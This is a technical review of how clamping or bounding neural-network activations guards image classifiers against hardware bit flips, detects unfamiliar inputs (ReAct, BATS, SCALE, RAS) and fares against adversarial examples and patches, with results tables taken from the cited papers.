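Backflip estimates the original value by working out which bit flipped. In a 32-bit floating-point number, changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2¹²⁸, and the same change in the next bit multiplies it by 2⁶⁴. If the original was below *high*, a result above *high* × 2⁶⁴ must come from a flip in the top bit. That bit is 0 only in numbers smaller than 2, so the original was small and 0 is a reasonable replacement. A result just above *high* more likely came from a value near *high*, so Backflip replaces it with *high*.

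Geissler and colleagues tested three classifiers on 1,000 photographs. They corrupted either weights or activations, flipping only sign and exponent bits because flips in the fraction bits had done no harm. The error rates are therefore about four times as high as they would be if the flips were spread over all 32 bits. Each table cell shows the percentage of silent data corruption with one fault, then with ten.

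| Fault and network | No protection | Clamping | Zeroing | Backflip | Averaging | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, ResNet-50 | 8.7 / 49.9 | 2.5 / 2.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
| Weights, VGG-16 | 11.8 / 65.0 | 8.3 / 53.5 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 9.0 |
| Weights, AlexNet | 10.9 / 62.4 | 5.0 / 54.9 | 0.1 / 1.2 | 0.1 / 1.2 | 0.1 / 1.2 | 1.6 / 21.1 |
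| Activations, ResNet-50 | 4.7 / 37.2 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 3.8 | 0.3 / 16.1 |
| Activations, VGG-16 | 5.0 / 40.4 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 1.3 | 0.2 / 8.2 |
| Activations, AlexNet | 3.8 / 31.9 | 0.3 / 2.7 | 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 16.4 | 1.0 / 24.2 |

Zeroing and clamping perform almost equally well when one activation is corrupt, but zeroing does much better when a weight is corrupt. A filter uses the same weights at every position in the image, so one bad weight can push a whole feature map out of range. Clamping then fills the map with the maximum value, as if the feature were present everywhere at full strength. Zeroing removes the feature, and the network often still works using the others.

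Suppose a unit in the next layer takes input from nine positions of the map, each with a weight of 0.1. Each activation is normally 0.3 and the bound is 5, so the correct contribution is 0.27. If a bad weight pushes all nine activations above the bound, the contribution becomes 4.5 with clamping and 0 with zeroing. If only one activation is corrupt, it becomes 0.74 with clamping and 0.24 with zeroing, and both errors may be small enough to ignore.

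Zeroing introduces a larger error than clamping when the outlier is genuine. In the earlier example with 1,000 activations and a bound of 3, clamping changed the fault-free sum by 3.2, and zeroing the same ten values would change it by 9.2. Zeroing therefore suits a loose bound, where nearly every outlier is a fault, and clamping is safer with a tight one. Clamping is also simpler to run, since it takes one operation in PyTorch and zeroing takes three.

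The low error rates for zeroing exclude runs that produced infinity or "not a number", which Geissler and colleagues count separately. With ten corrupted weights, these made up about 22% of runs in VGG-16 and 26% in AlexNet, and range restriction did not reduce them. These failures are easy to detect, but the system must then repeat the computation or switch to a backup.

### From error rates to a safety case

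A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Geissler and colleagues build a prototype around three claims: the system detects critical faults, it reduces their effects, and the remaining errors are no more severe than before. They estimate risk by adding up, over all types of fault,

P(failure) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))] × severity

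P(failure) is the chance that the fault occurs, which range restriction cannot change.

One study tested detection by injecting one random fault per image, and about 99% or more of the wrong answers came with an out-of-range value. The false alarm rate varied by network. When the faults were in activations, and counting only alarms that ended in a right or wrong answer, 98% of alarms were genuine in ResNet-50 and 82% in VGG-16.

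They measured how severe the errors were on traffic camera images. Mistaking a pedestrian for a car, or a car for background, counted as critical because a vehicle might then drive less cautiously, but mistaking a car for a truck did not. With ten corrupted weights, an unprotected ResNet-50 misclassified 33.1% of images, including 12.0% of images with critical errors. Clamping reduced these figures to 4.1% and 1.5%, and zeroing reduced both to 0.0%.

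The argument holds only if the profiling data is suitable, the simulated faults resemble real ones, the number format has eight exponent bits, and a backup is available for failures that the system can detect but not correct. A manufacturer that changes the number format would need new evidence.

### Integer formats as built-in bounds

Many networks store each weight as an 8-bit integer, which is multiplied by a scale shared by a group of weights. If the scale is 0.004, the integers from −128 to 127 represent weights from −0.512 to 0.508. Any number of bit flips in the integer will leave the weight within that range. The worst single flip changes the weight by 128 steps, or 0.512, whereas a single flip in a floating-point weight can multiply it by 2¹²⁸.

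Quantized activations have the same property. With four bits and a ceiling of 3, PACT stores an activation of 0.4 as the integer 2. Flipping the top bit gives 10, which represents 2.0. The error of 1.6 may still matter, but a clamp at 3 would not detect it.

Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, tested whether clipping helps in this situation. They trained networks to predict a quantity, such as a house price, on six tasks, stored the weights as 8-bit integers, and flipped clusters of neighboring bits. With the unprotected network's extra prediction error set at 1.00, the median over a wide range of fault rates was 1.00 with simple clipping and 0.99 with Ranger, so neither made a meaningful difference.

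Their own method reached 0.72. It trains the network so that its weights and activations follow a regular pattern, then uses the undamaged values to rebuild those that break the pattern. This suggests that much of the remaining damage lay within the normal range and needed a different kind of repair. The tasks also put clipping at a disadvantage because they involved predicting quantities, which depend on the exact size of the activations, as the steering angles did in Ranger's tests.

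The built-in limit depends on the scale, which is usually a floating-point number. Ma and Bloom assumed the scales were protected and did not corrupt them. A flipped exponent bit in a scale could enlarge every weight that uses it, and clipping activations might then be useful again.

The width of an integer format's range also matters. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) reports CIFAR-10 error rates for quantized networks trained with different limits on their weights. With 2.5% of the bits flipped, the error rate was 83.24% at the loosest limit, 1, and 8.46% at a limit of 0.1. Tightening the limit further to 0.05 raised the error rate without flipped bits from 6.02% to 7.54%. Limits on activations involve a similar trade-off.

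### Signs of a badly set bound

Even without faults, a bound that is too tight can lower accuracy when the engineer turns the restriction on, or ordinary inputs may regularly produce values outside the range. The engineer should test for this on data separate from the profiling data and check conditions such as night driving individually, because a good average can hide a problem in one of them. With per-neuron bounds, a neuron that stays at zero throughout profiling gets an upper bound of zero, so the restriction permanently disables it.

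A bound that is too loose can go unnoticed until someone injects faults. The network then gives wrong answers even though no value crosses the bound, or it is hardly more accurate than the unprotected network. If zeroing out-of-range values gives much better accuracy than clamping them to the bound, as in VGG-16, this suggests that the bound itself is high enough to do damage. If the bound rises sharply when the engineer adds more profiling data, a few extreme inputs are probably setting it. A learned bound that barely moves from a high starting value may be stuck because too few activations reach it.

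In an integer network, the number format may already keep every value within the clamp's bound. The clamp then never acts during fault injection and is useless, even if its bound is set correctly.

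## Detecting unfamiliar inputs by truncating activations

An image classifier gives every picture one of the labels it learned in training, even if none of them fits. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection computes a score for each input and rejects the input if the score is too low. Clamping activations can make that score more reliable, but the upper limit must be much lower than the one used to protect against hardware faults. ReAct, the best-known clamping method for OOD detection, clamps about one in ten activations on ordinary inputs.

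### The energy score

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and a simple OOD detector uses the highest probability as its score. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the top class the same probability (66.5%) as logits of 12, 11 and 10, even though the network responded far more strongly in the second case.

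The energy score keeps that information. For an input x and K classes, it is

S(x) = log(e^f₁(x) + e^f₂(x) + … + e^f_K(x))

where f₁(x) is the logit for the first class, and so on. The two sets of logits above score 2.4 and 12.4. When one logit is well ahead of the rest, the energy score is almost equal to it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, describe the score as an estimate, up to a constant, of the logarithm of how probable the input is under the training data. A higher score therefore means a more familiar input. (The energy itself is the same quantity with a minus sign.)

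Researchers usually set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. Many add AUROC, the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

Sun and colleagues tested ReAct mainly on ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 object categories. Their unfamiliar pictures came from four other collections: iNaturalist (plants), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures, with overlapping categories left out. Measured by FPR95, the highest softmax probability accepted an average of 66.95% of the unfamiliar pictures, and the energy score accepted 58.41%.

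### How ReAct changes the score

ReAct truncates the activations of the penultimate layer, which the last layer combines into logits. The average activation was nearly the same for every unit on ImageNet pictures but varied widely on unfamiliar ones, with sharp peaks in some units. These peaks can raise a logit, and therefore the energy score, for a picture that should score low.

The method has three steps:

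1. Profile the network on familiar images and choose a ceiling c, such as the 90th percentile of the penultimate activations.
2. For each new input, replace every penultimate activation z with min(z, c).
3. Compute the logits and the energy score from the clamped activations, and reject the input if the score is below the threshold.

Suppose ten activations feed one class, each with a weight of 1. A familiar picture produces ten activations of 0.6, so its logit is 6. An unfamiliar picture produces eight activations of 0.2 and two of 3, so its logit is 7.6, and this higher logit makes it seem more familiar. Clipping each activation at 1 leaves the first logit at 6 and lowers the second to 3.6.

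Sun and colleagues measured how the choice of ceiling affects both detection and ordinary accuracy:

| Percentile | Ceiling c | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clamp | none | 58.41% | 86.17% | 75.08% |
| 99th | 2.25 | 44.57% | 90.45% | 75.12% |
| 95th | 1.50 | 35.39% | 92.39% | 74.76% |
| 90th | 1.00 | 31.43% | 92.95% | 73.75% |
| 85th | 0.84 | 34.08% | 92.05% | 72.91% |
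| 80th | 0.72 | 41.51% | 89.54% | 71.93% |
| 65th | 0.50 | 74.62% | 74.14% | 67.14% |
| 10th | 0.06 | 74.70% | 57.55% | 1.22% |

Clamping at the 99th percentile gives half of the improvement without reducing accuracy. Detection is best at the 90th percentile, where accuracy is 1.33 points lower. Clamping at lower percentiles removes so much of the difference between strong and weak activations that detection also gets worse, and at the 65th percentile it is worse than with no clamp. Sun and colleagues chose the 90th percentile using images of random noise, so they did not need samples of the unfamiliar images they would later test.

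A system can avoid the loss of accuracy from clamping by computing the logits twice. It uses the logits from the clamped activations to decide whether to accept a picture, and the logits from the original activations to label the pictures it accepts. Accepted pictures therefore get the same labels that the unmodified network would have given them, and the only extra work is a second pass through the last layer. This method doesn't work for protection against hardware faults, because the original activations may be corrupted.

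The improvement varied widely among the test sets included in the average. FPR95 fell from 55.72% to 20.38% on iNaturalist but only from 53.72% to 47.30% on Textures. The benefit also depends on the network and its training data. For a smaller ResNet, FPR95 fell from 35.60% to 32.91% when the network was trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and from 71.93% to 59.61% when it was trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100.

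### Why the peaks occur and why trimming them might help

Sun and colleagues explain the improvement with a model of a single activation. They assume that on familiar inputs it follows a rectified Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ whose negative values become 0, as ReLU would make them. Clamping at c then lowers the average activation by

σ φ((c − μ)/σ) − (c − μ) [1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ)]

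where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve below it. On unfamiliar inputs, the model makes the curve wider and stretches its upper side.

A larger σ and a wider upper side of the curve both increase the average amount an activation loses to clamping. With μ = 0.5 and a ceiling of 1, an activation with σ = 0.5 loses 0.04 on average. Doubling σ raises the loss to 0.20, and also making the upper side 40% wider raises it to 0.48. Clamping should therefore lower activations more for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. Because the logits are weighted sums of activations, Sun and colleagues conclude that the logits also fall further for unfamiliar inputs.

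That last step requires the weights for each class to add up to a positive number. Sun and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every weight achieves this without changing the predicted probabilities. But it changes the energy score, because every logit rises by the constant times the sum of the activations. The argument must therefore still assume positive sums for the energy score, although the experiments worked without enforcing this. The argument also concerns average scores, while FPR95 depends on how much the two sets of scores overlap.

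Sun and colleagues suspect that batch normalization causes the peaks. The mean and variance it uses for rescaling come from the training data and may be badly wrong for unfamiliar pictures. To test this, they recalculated both on a batch of unfamiliar pictures, and the peaks disappeared. On iNaturalist, AUROC rose from 89.95% to 99.59%, compared with 96.22% for ReAct. A deployed system could not do this, because it would need a batch of pictures already known to be unfamiliar.

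Batch normalization can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained with group normalization or weight normalization instead had similarly erratic activations on unfamiliar pictures. ReAct also lowered their FPR95, from 66.28% to 51.58% with group normalization and from 50.34% to 26.80% with weight normalization. Sun and colleagues suggest that training adapts all these networks to familiar data, which leaves their behavior on other data poorly controlled.

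### Low activations and separate ranges for each channel

ReAct changes only high activations. Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, looked for the best possible replacement g(z) for an activation z. They wanted to widen the gap between the average familiar and unfamiliar activation while changing familiar activations as little as possible. The solution is

g(z) = z + λ (1 − p_out(z) / p_in(z))

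where p_in(z) and p_out(z) are how common the value z is on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and λ sets how much weight the gap receives. The formula raises values that are more common on familiar inputs and lowers those that are more common on unfamiliar ones. With ImageNet as the familiar data, it lowered very high activations, as ReAct does, but it also lowered very low ones and raised those in between.

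VRA approximates this shape by setting activations below one threshold to zero and clamping those above a second, higher threshold. Candidates for the lower threshold ranged from the 50th to the 70th percentile, so VRA zeroes at least half of the ordinary activations. On ResNet-50, its average FPR95 was 25.49%, compared with 31.43% for ReAct, and a variant that also raises the middle values reached 23.31%. Almost all of VRA's gain came from Textures, where FPR95 fell from 47.30% to 21.47%. VRA was slightly worse than ReAct on SUN and Places, so low activations evidently matter for only some kinds of unfamiliar image.

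Xu, Lian and colleagues also got near-perfect detection by calculating g(z) from the actual distributions of the test images. This suggests that a rule for single activations could in principle do much better than ReAct, but in practice p_out is unknown for images the system has not yet received.

Zhu and colleagues also clamp activations, but their method, BATS, uses a different range. It limits each channel's activations to μ ± λσ, where μ and σ are now the channel's own mean and standard deviation and λ sets the width. Batch normalization already stores both values in the network, so BATS needs no profiling, but it works only on networks that use batch normalization. They argue that extreme activations are rare in training, so a classifier handles them poorly whether the input is familiar or not.

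According to the paper, clamping helps by making the scores of familiar inputs vary less, though it also distorts the activations somewhat. At λ = 1, clamping roughly halves the variance of a normally distributed activation and lowers its average after ReLU by about 0.08σ. At λ = 2, it removes only 8% of the variance and shifts the average by less than 0.01σ. λ therefore has to be small enough to reduce the variance but large enough to avoid too much distortion.

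BATS reached an average FPR95 of 27.11% on ResNet-50, compared with 32.22% for ReAct. Zhu and colleagues also tried clamping at different depths of ResNet-50, which has four blocks of layers. Clamping only the first block's output raised FPR95 slightly, from 58.16% to 59.08%. Clamping only the last block's output gave nearly all the benefit of clamping all four, which lowered FPR95 to 26.12%. Early layers respond to edges and colors, which familiar and unfamiliar pictures share. An OOD detector can therefore focus on the last layers, whereas Ranger has to protect every layer because a hardware fault can occur in any of them.

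BATS assumes that activations follow a bell curve. Gao, He and colleagues (2025) found in *TSRE* that many channels have clearly lopsided distributions, so a range centered on the mean can let in abnormal values on one side and cut off normal ones on the other. TSRE shifts each channel's range to correct for this and adjusts its width according to how active the channel is and how well it distinguishes the classes. On ResNet-50, TSRE had an average FPR95 of 20.85%, compared with 23.68% for LAPS (an earlier method with a different range width for each channel), 30.16% for BATS and 32.68% for ReAct. BATS did better than TSRE on Textures, though.

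TSRE shifts a channel's range by subtracting skewness, a unitless measure of lopsidedness, directly from the bounds. This is a weakness because the same skewness causes a large relative shift in a channel with small activations and hardly any in one with large activations.

Comparisons between these papers need care because the same method can get quite different results in different papers. On MobileNet-V2, a small network for phones, Zhu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 41.09% for BATS and 46.70% for ReAct. Gao and colleagues report 53.11% for BATS and 50.18% for ReAct, which reverses the ranking. A difference of a few points between methods may depend more on the settings than on the methods themselves.

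### Scaling in place of truncation

Keeping only the highest activations should work badly if high activations are simply harmful. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) tests this approach with a method called ASH, which sets most of an input's penultimate-layer activations to zero and keeps the highest. ASH-P leaves the remaining activations unchanged, ASH-B sets them all to the same positive value, and ASH-S multiplies them by e^r, where r is the sum of the activations before pruning divided by the sum after it.

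On ResNet-50 and the same four test sets, ASH-P had an average FPR95 of 50.32%, only moderately better than the plain energy score. ASH-B reached 22.73% and ASH-S 22.80%, both much better than ReAct, even though ASH-S enlarges the activations that ReAct trims. The large difference between ASH-P and ASH-S suggested that the multiplication accounted for most of the improvement, although ASH-P also pruned 60% of the activations and ASH-S 90%.

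Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, tested this by removing the pruning. Their method, SCALE, keeps every activation and multiplies each by e^r, where r is the sum of all the activations divided by the sum of the highest 15%. If the highest 15% account for half of the total, r is 2 and the multiplier is 7.4. If they account for 40%, r is 2.5 and the multiplier is 12.2. An input whose activity is spread over many units therefore gets a larger multiplier.

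On ImageNet, unfamiliar images tend to concentrate more of their activity in a few units than familiar images do, which helps explain why ReAct and SCALE both work. ReAct trims these peaks, which lowers the scores of unfamiliar images, while SCALE raises the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones.

SCALE also preserves accuracy. Multiplying every activation by the same number leaves the order of the classes unchanged, apart from the effect of the small constants that the last layer adds. Xu, Chen and colleagues compared the methods on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that separates "near" unfamiliar pictures, which resemble the training categories, from "far" ones:

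| Method on ResNet-50 | FPR95, near | FPR95, far | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 68.56% | 38.40% | 76.18% |
| ReAct | 66.75% | 26.31% | 75.58% |
| ASH-S | 62.03% | 16.86% | 75.51% |
| SCALE | 59.76% | 16.53% | 76.18% |

On unfamiliar pictures that resemble the training data, ReAct hardly improves on the energy score, and even SCALE accepts about 60% of them as familiar. The large gains in the other papers came mostly from pictures that look very different from the training data.

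Xu, Chen and colleagues conclude that removing low activations hurts detection, which seems to conflict with VRA. Their proof assumes that the mean activation divided by the standard deviation is higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) tested this assumption on the four main OpenOOD setups and found it false in three. In those three, pruning separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than scaling did over a wide range of percentiles. The better method therefore depends on the network and the data.

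### Finding a rule that suits the network

Since no fixed rule fits every network, another option is to calculate one. In *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) divided the range of penultimate activations into 100 intervals and gave each a multiplier. They chose the multipliers that maximize the gap between the average top logit on familiar inputs and on unfamiliar ones. They required the squares of the multipliers to add up to 100, because otherwise doubling every multiplier would double the gap without separating the inputs any better.

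The multipliers calculated for ResNet-50 followed much the same pattern as those of ReAct and VRA. Very high activations got a low multiplier, which is also the effect of ReAct's clamping. The calculated rule reversed the sign of the lowest activations, whereas VRA sets them to zero. ReAct and VRA were designed in different ways, but both look like approximations of this rule.

The calculation needs samples of unfamiliar inputs, so Zhao and colleagues also derived a version that doesn't use them. It makes each multiplier proportional to how much the activations in that interval contribute, on average, to the top logit on familiar inputs. They reason that leaving out the unfamiliar inputs should change the solution little, because those that resemble the training data will have similar contributions and those that are very different will have small ones. In their experiments, this version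 did almost as well as the one that used unfamiliar samples.

Zhao and colleagues also found that some methods with excellent results on standard benchmarks were no better than guessing on transformers. Guglielmo and Masana's tests from 2026 include a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and a modern convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B. Their own method, RAS, sorts an input's penultimate activations and replaces the highest with the average highest activation on familiar data, the second highest with the average second highest, and so on. After this step every input has the same set of values, and only their assignment to units differs. The table gives FPR95 for each method combined with the energy score:

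| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 48.24% | 50.46% | 93.29% | 88.48% |
| ReAct | 51.12% | 42.46% | 64.06% | 66.15% |
| ASH-S | 77.47% | 35.05% | 99.67% | 98.71% |
| SCALE | 71.77% | 34.02% | 76.53% | 89.52% |
| RAS | 40.16% | 40.92% | 45.29% | 55.19% |

ASH-S and SCALE perform best on ResNet-50 but fail on ViT. ViT and ConvNeXt don't apply ReLU before the last layer, so their penultimate activations can be negative. Suppose the positive activations sum to 10 and the negative ones to −9, for a total of 1. If the highest activations sum to 8, r is 1/8, or 0.125. Because negative activations can shrink r this way, or even push it below zero, r no longer measures how concentrated the activity is. The AUROC for ASH-S on ViT was 22.68%, which means unfamiliar pictures usually scored higher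 than familiar ones.

ReAct works better because a ceiling still makes sense when some activations are negative. It clearly improved on the energy score for ViT, but the system still accepted two thirds of the unfamiliar pictures. RAS had the lowest FPR95 in seven of the eight combinations that Guglielmo and Masana tested, even though they gave the competing methods their best settings and RAS has no settings to tune. Its FPR95 on ViT was 55.19%, which is still far too high for a system that must reliably refuse unfamiliar inputs.

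On CIFAR-10, ReAct performed slightly worse than no clamping, probably because the highest activations were weaker on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones. ReAct relies on the opposite pattern, which was seen on ImageNet but does not hold for every network and dataset.

Guglielmo and Masana's results also raise doubts about Sun and colleagues' explanation even where its premise holds. They split RAS into one half that only lowers activations and another that only raises them. On ImageNet, the lowering half reduced the average energy score by 0.99 for familiar pictures and by about 0.47 for unfamiliar ones. This narrowed the gap between the averages, yet AUROC rose by 2.01 points.

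The improvement came from a narrower spread of scores. For familiar pictures, the standard deviation fell from 4.38 to 3.29, so fewer of them had unusually low scores and the threshold could be stricter. If the scores followed a bell curve, the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures would rise from about 10.0 to 10.7, even though their average score fell. RAS has a different target for each rank instead of one ceiling, so this doesn't directly test ReAct, but the result fits Zhu and colleagues' view that clamping works by reducing variance. The part of RAS that raises activations improved AUROC by 2.17 points, which an excess of high activations cannot explain.

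### Alarms for activations outside their recorded range

An out-of-range alarm, like those used for hardware faults, can also flag unfamiliar inputs without computing a score. An interval monitor is one such alarm, with a separate recorded range for each unit. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) proposed an interval monitor that groups the recorded activations by class and draws boxes around them. The alarm goes off if a new input's activations lie outside every box for the class the network predicts.

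The false-alarm rate depends on the number of intervals and the amount of profiling data. Suppose the monitor has profiled n familiar inputs and a new one comes from the same source. The chance that the new input exceeds every profiled value for a given unit is at most 1/(n + 1). For m units, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most m/(n + 1), or twice that if the monitor also checks lower bounds.

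With 512 units and 50,000 profiling images, the limit is about 1% for record highs. If the monitor keeps separate intervals for ten classes with 5,000 images each, the limit rises to about 10%. The actual rate will be lower if the same images set the records for many units. It can exceed the limit if the profiling images are the training images, because the network may respond differently to images it was trained on.

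Wider or fewer intervals cause fewer false alarms. Ranger's bounds, one per layer, would give a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Such loose bounds suit hardware faults, but unfamiliar pictures change activations far less than faults do. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the highest activations for unfamiliar pictures were on average lower than those for familiar ones, so a monitor that flags only unusually high values would miss many unfamiliar pictures.

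An attacker can exploit the same gap. In the example with ten activations, raising the eight small ones from 0.2 to 0.9 would lift the unfamiliar picture's clamped logit from 3.6 to 9.2, well above the familiar picture's 6. Against RAS, the attacker would only need to change which units rank highest, since every input ends up with the same set of values. The error rates above don't apply to adaptive attacks like these, because the benchmark pictures are ordinary photographs, textures and digits that nobody has altered to get past a detector. Zhu and colleagues also tested BATS on natural adversarial examples, where it did better than the competing methods, but these too are unaltered photographs, which classifiers happen to get wrong.

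## Adversarial examples: what a bound stops and what passes

An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a picture usually starts with an ordinary picture and looks for the most harmful change that alters no pixel by more than a small amount ε, so that a person hardly notices. To find that change, the attacker usually uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the network's error (the loss) would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Iterative attacks are stronger because they take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient each time. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the network's weights and any defense added to it.

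### The case for a bounded activation

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat argued in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that small pixel changes do harm by growing as they pass through the layers. They replaced ReLU, which has no upper limit, with a bounded ReLU that clamps each activation between 0 and t. They trained with t = 1 for the whole network, whereas Ranger adds bounds to a network that is already trained.

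In tests on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, FGSM changed each pixel by up to a tenth of its range. The bound raised a plain convolutional network's accuracy under this attack from 73.88% to 87.74%, but lowered accuracy from 61.88% to 58.51% in a similar network with a residual connection.

The full defense also trains the network on images with random noise added, and the noise seems to account for most of the robustness. Zantedeschi and colleagues tested noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 with five attacks transferred from another network, and the bounded network was less accurate than the unbounded one under all five. On MNIST, the bounded network's loss was about three times as sensitive to small changes in the image, although FGSM needed slightly larger changes to fool it.

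Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had already tried bounded functions on a much larger network, Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. They also used adversarial training on all their networks, mixing correctly labeled adversarial examples from a one-step attack into the training data. The table gives accuracy under an iterative attack that pushes each picture toward the label to which the network gives the lowest probability, with ε on a scale of 0 to 255.

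| Size of change | ReLU | ReLU6 | tanh | x / (1 + 0.1x²) for positive x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.5% | 77.7% | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| ε = 2 | 30.2% | 39.8% | 35.8% | 47.0% |
| ε = 4 | 8.0% | 13.7% | 6.6% | 25.8% |
| ε = 8 | 3.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| ε = 16 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 2.4% |

ReLU6 didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, and it gained 9.6 points at the smallest ε but only 0.3 at the largest. The function in the last column, which did best, peaks at about 1.6 and then falls back toward 0, so it works like gradual zeroing. Tanh is also bounded but did worse than ReLU from ε = 4 upward, so a bound isn't enough by itself.

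Kurakin and colleagues concluded that such functions could serve as an additional defense against iterative attacks. However, the attack ran for only two or three steps at ε = 2, where the gains were among the largest, and for 20 steps at ε = 16, where the gains almost disappeared.

### What a bound guarantees

Clamping never increases the difference between two values. Inside the range it leaves the difference as it is, and outside the range it reduces it, possibly to zero. For any two activations a and b,

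|clamp(a) − clamp(b)| ≤ |a − b|

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can multiply the difference between two inputs. It is 1 for both a clamp and ReLU. The growth that Zantedeschi and colleagues wanted to prevent comes from the weights, which clamping doesn't change. If each of three layers can double a change, an input change of 0.1 can grow to 0.8. Replacing ReLU with a clamp leaves that limit at 0.8 as long as the activations stay in range.

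A clamp also limits the total change in a layer, which ReLU does not. If n activations all lie between 0 and t, each can change by at most t. The length of the whole change, calculated as the square root of the sum of squares, is then at most

√(t² + t² + … + t²) = t√n

Zantedeschi and colleagues make this stability argument, writing the limit as t‖**1**‖, where **1** is a vector of n ones. They note that it holds for any learned weights. Their comparable limit for ReLU is M‖Δx‖, where ‖Δx‖ is the size of the input change and M is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which can be very large in a deep network.

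Together, the two facts mean that a change of length d in a layer's activations has a length of at most d or t√n after clamping, whichever is smaller. With 1,000 activations and t = 1, t√n is 31.6. If an attack moves each activation by 0.02, the change has a length of 0.63, so the t√n limit has no effect on it.

Lowering t far enough to stop such an attack would also remove the information the network needs. Suppose the 1,000 activations feed one logit through weights of size 0.05. With t = 1, the logit can change by up to 1,000 × 0.05 × 1, or 50. Limiting an attack to a change of 1 would require t = 0.02. Two ordinary pictures then couldn't differ by more than 1 in this logit either, because the limit applies to every input.

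### A thousand small changes

Let the same 1,000 activations have a recorded range of 0 to 3 and values near 0.5. The attacker raises each activation with a positive weight to 0.52 and lowers each one with a negative weight to 0.48. Every change moves the logit in the same direction, so the total shift is

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1.0

Every activation is still far inside its range, so the clamp does nothing. If the correct label was ahead by less than 1, the network now mislabels the picture.

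A single hardware fault in this layer could do less damage, because after clamping it can move one activation by at most 3, which shifts the logit by at most 0.15. Random noise would also do less damage, because its effects mostly cancel. If each activation moved by 0.02 in a random direction, the typical shift would be about 0.03.

A tighter ceiling doesn't help much. A ceiling like ReAct's clips a tenth of the activations, and even if the attacker could not move those, the remaining 900 would still shift the logit by 0.9.

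Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the same sum to explain why adversarial examples exist. If n inputs each change by ε and the average weight has size m, the output can change by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays fixed. They proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around a given picture.

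That explanation may be wrong for whole networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it by finding exactly where a network switches from one linear function to another. Images and their adversarial versions lay in different linear regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The example above does not depend on the explanation, because a logit is always a weighted sum of the penultimate activations. But the example does not show whether an attacker can find a small change to the pixels that moves so many activations in the right directions.

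Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, showed that small pixel changes are enough to defeat the bounded ReLU. They could not get the original code, so they rebuilt the defense from its description. They then ran their standard iterative attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, without adapting it to the defense. The attack succeeded on every image, whichever parts of the defense were in place. The table shows the average size of the change it needed.

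| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded ReLU | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Training with noise | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 2.58 | 0.67 |

The bound alone forced the attacker to make changes about 5% larger on MNIST and 4% larger on CIFAR-10. Once the network had trained with noise, the bound made almost no difference. Zantedeschi and colleagues measured an improvement with FGSM, but a stronger attack removed nearly all of it.

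### Patches, where large values carry the attack

An attacker who has to fool a camera can't adjust every pixel, but can print a universal adversarial patch, a small pattern that makes a classifier give one chosen label, such as "toaster", for almost any picture, wherever the patch appears in it. The attacker can set the pixels inside the patch to any value but leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. A backdoor trigger can look similar, but it works only on a model that someone has tampered with.

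*Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that such patches produce unusually large values. The activations of all the channels at one location in the image form a feature vector, and many networks average these vectors over all locations just before the last layer. A patch directly influences only a few locations, so the vectors there must be long to outweigh all the others. Yu and colleagues roughly estimated that in ResNet-50 a patch must change at least one vector by at least 2.2 times the average vector length. The estimate held for 99.2% of the images they tested.

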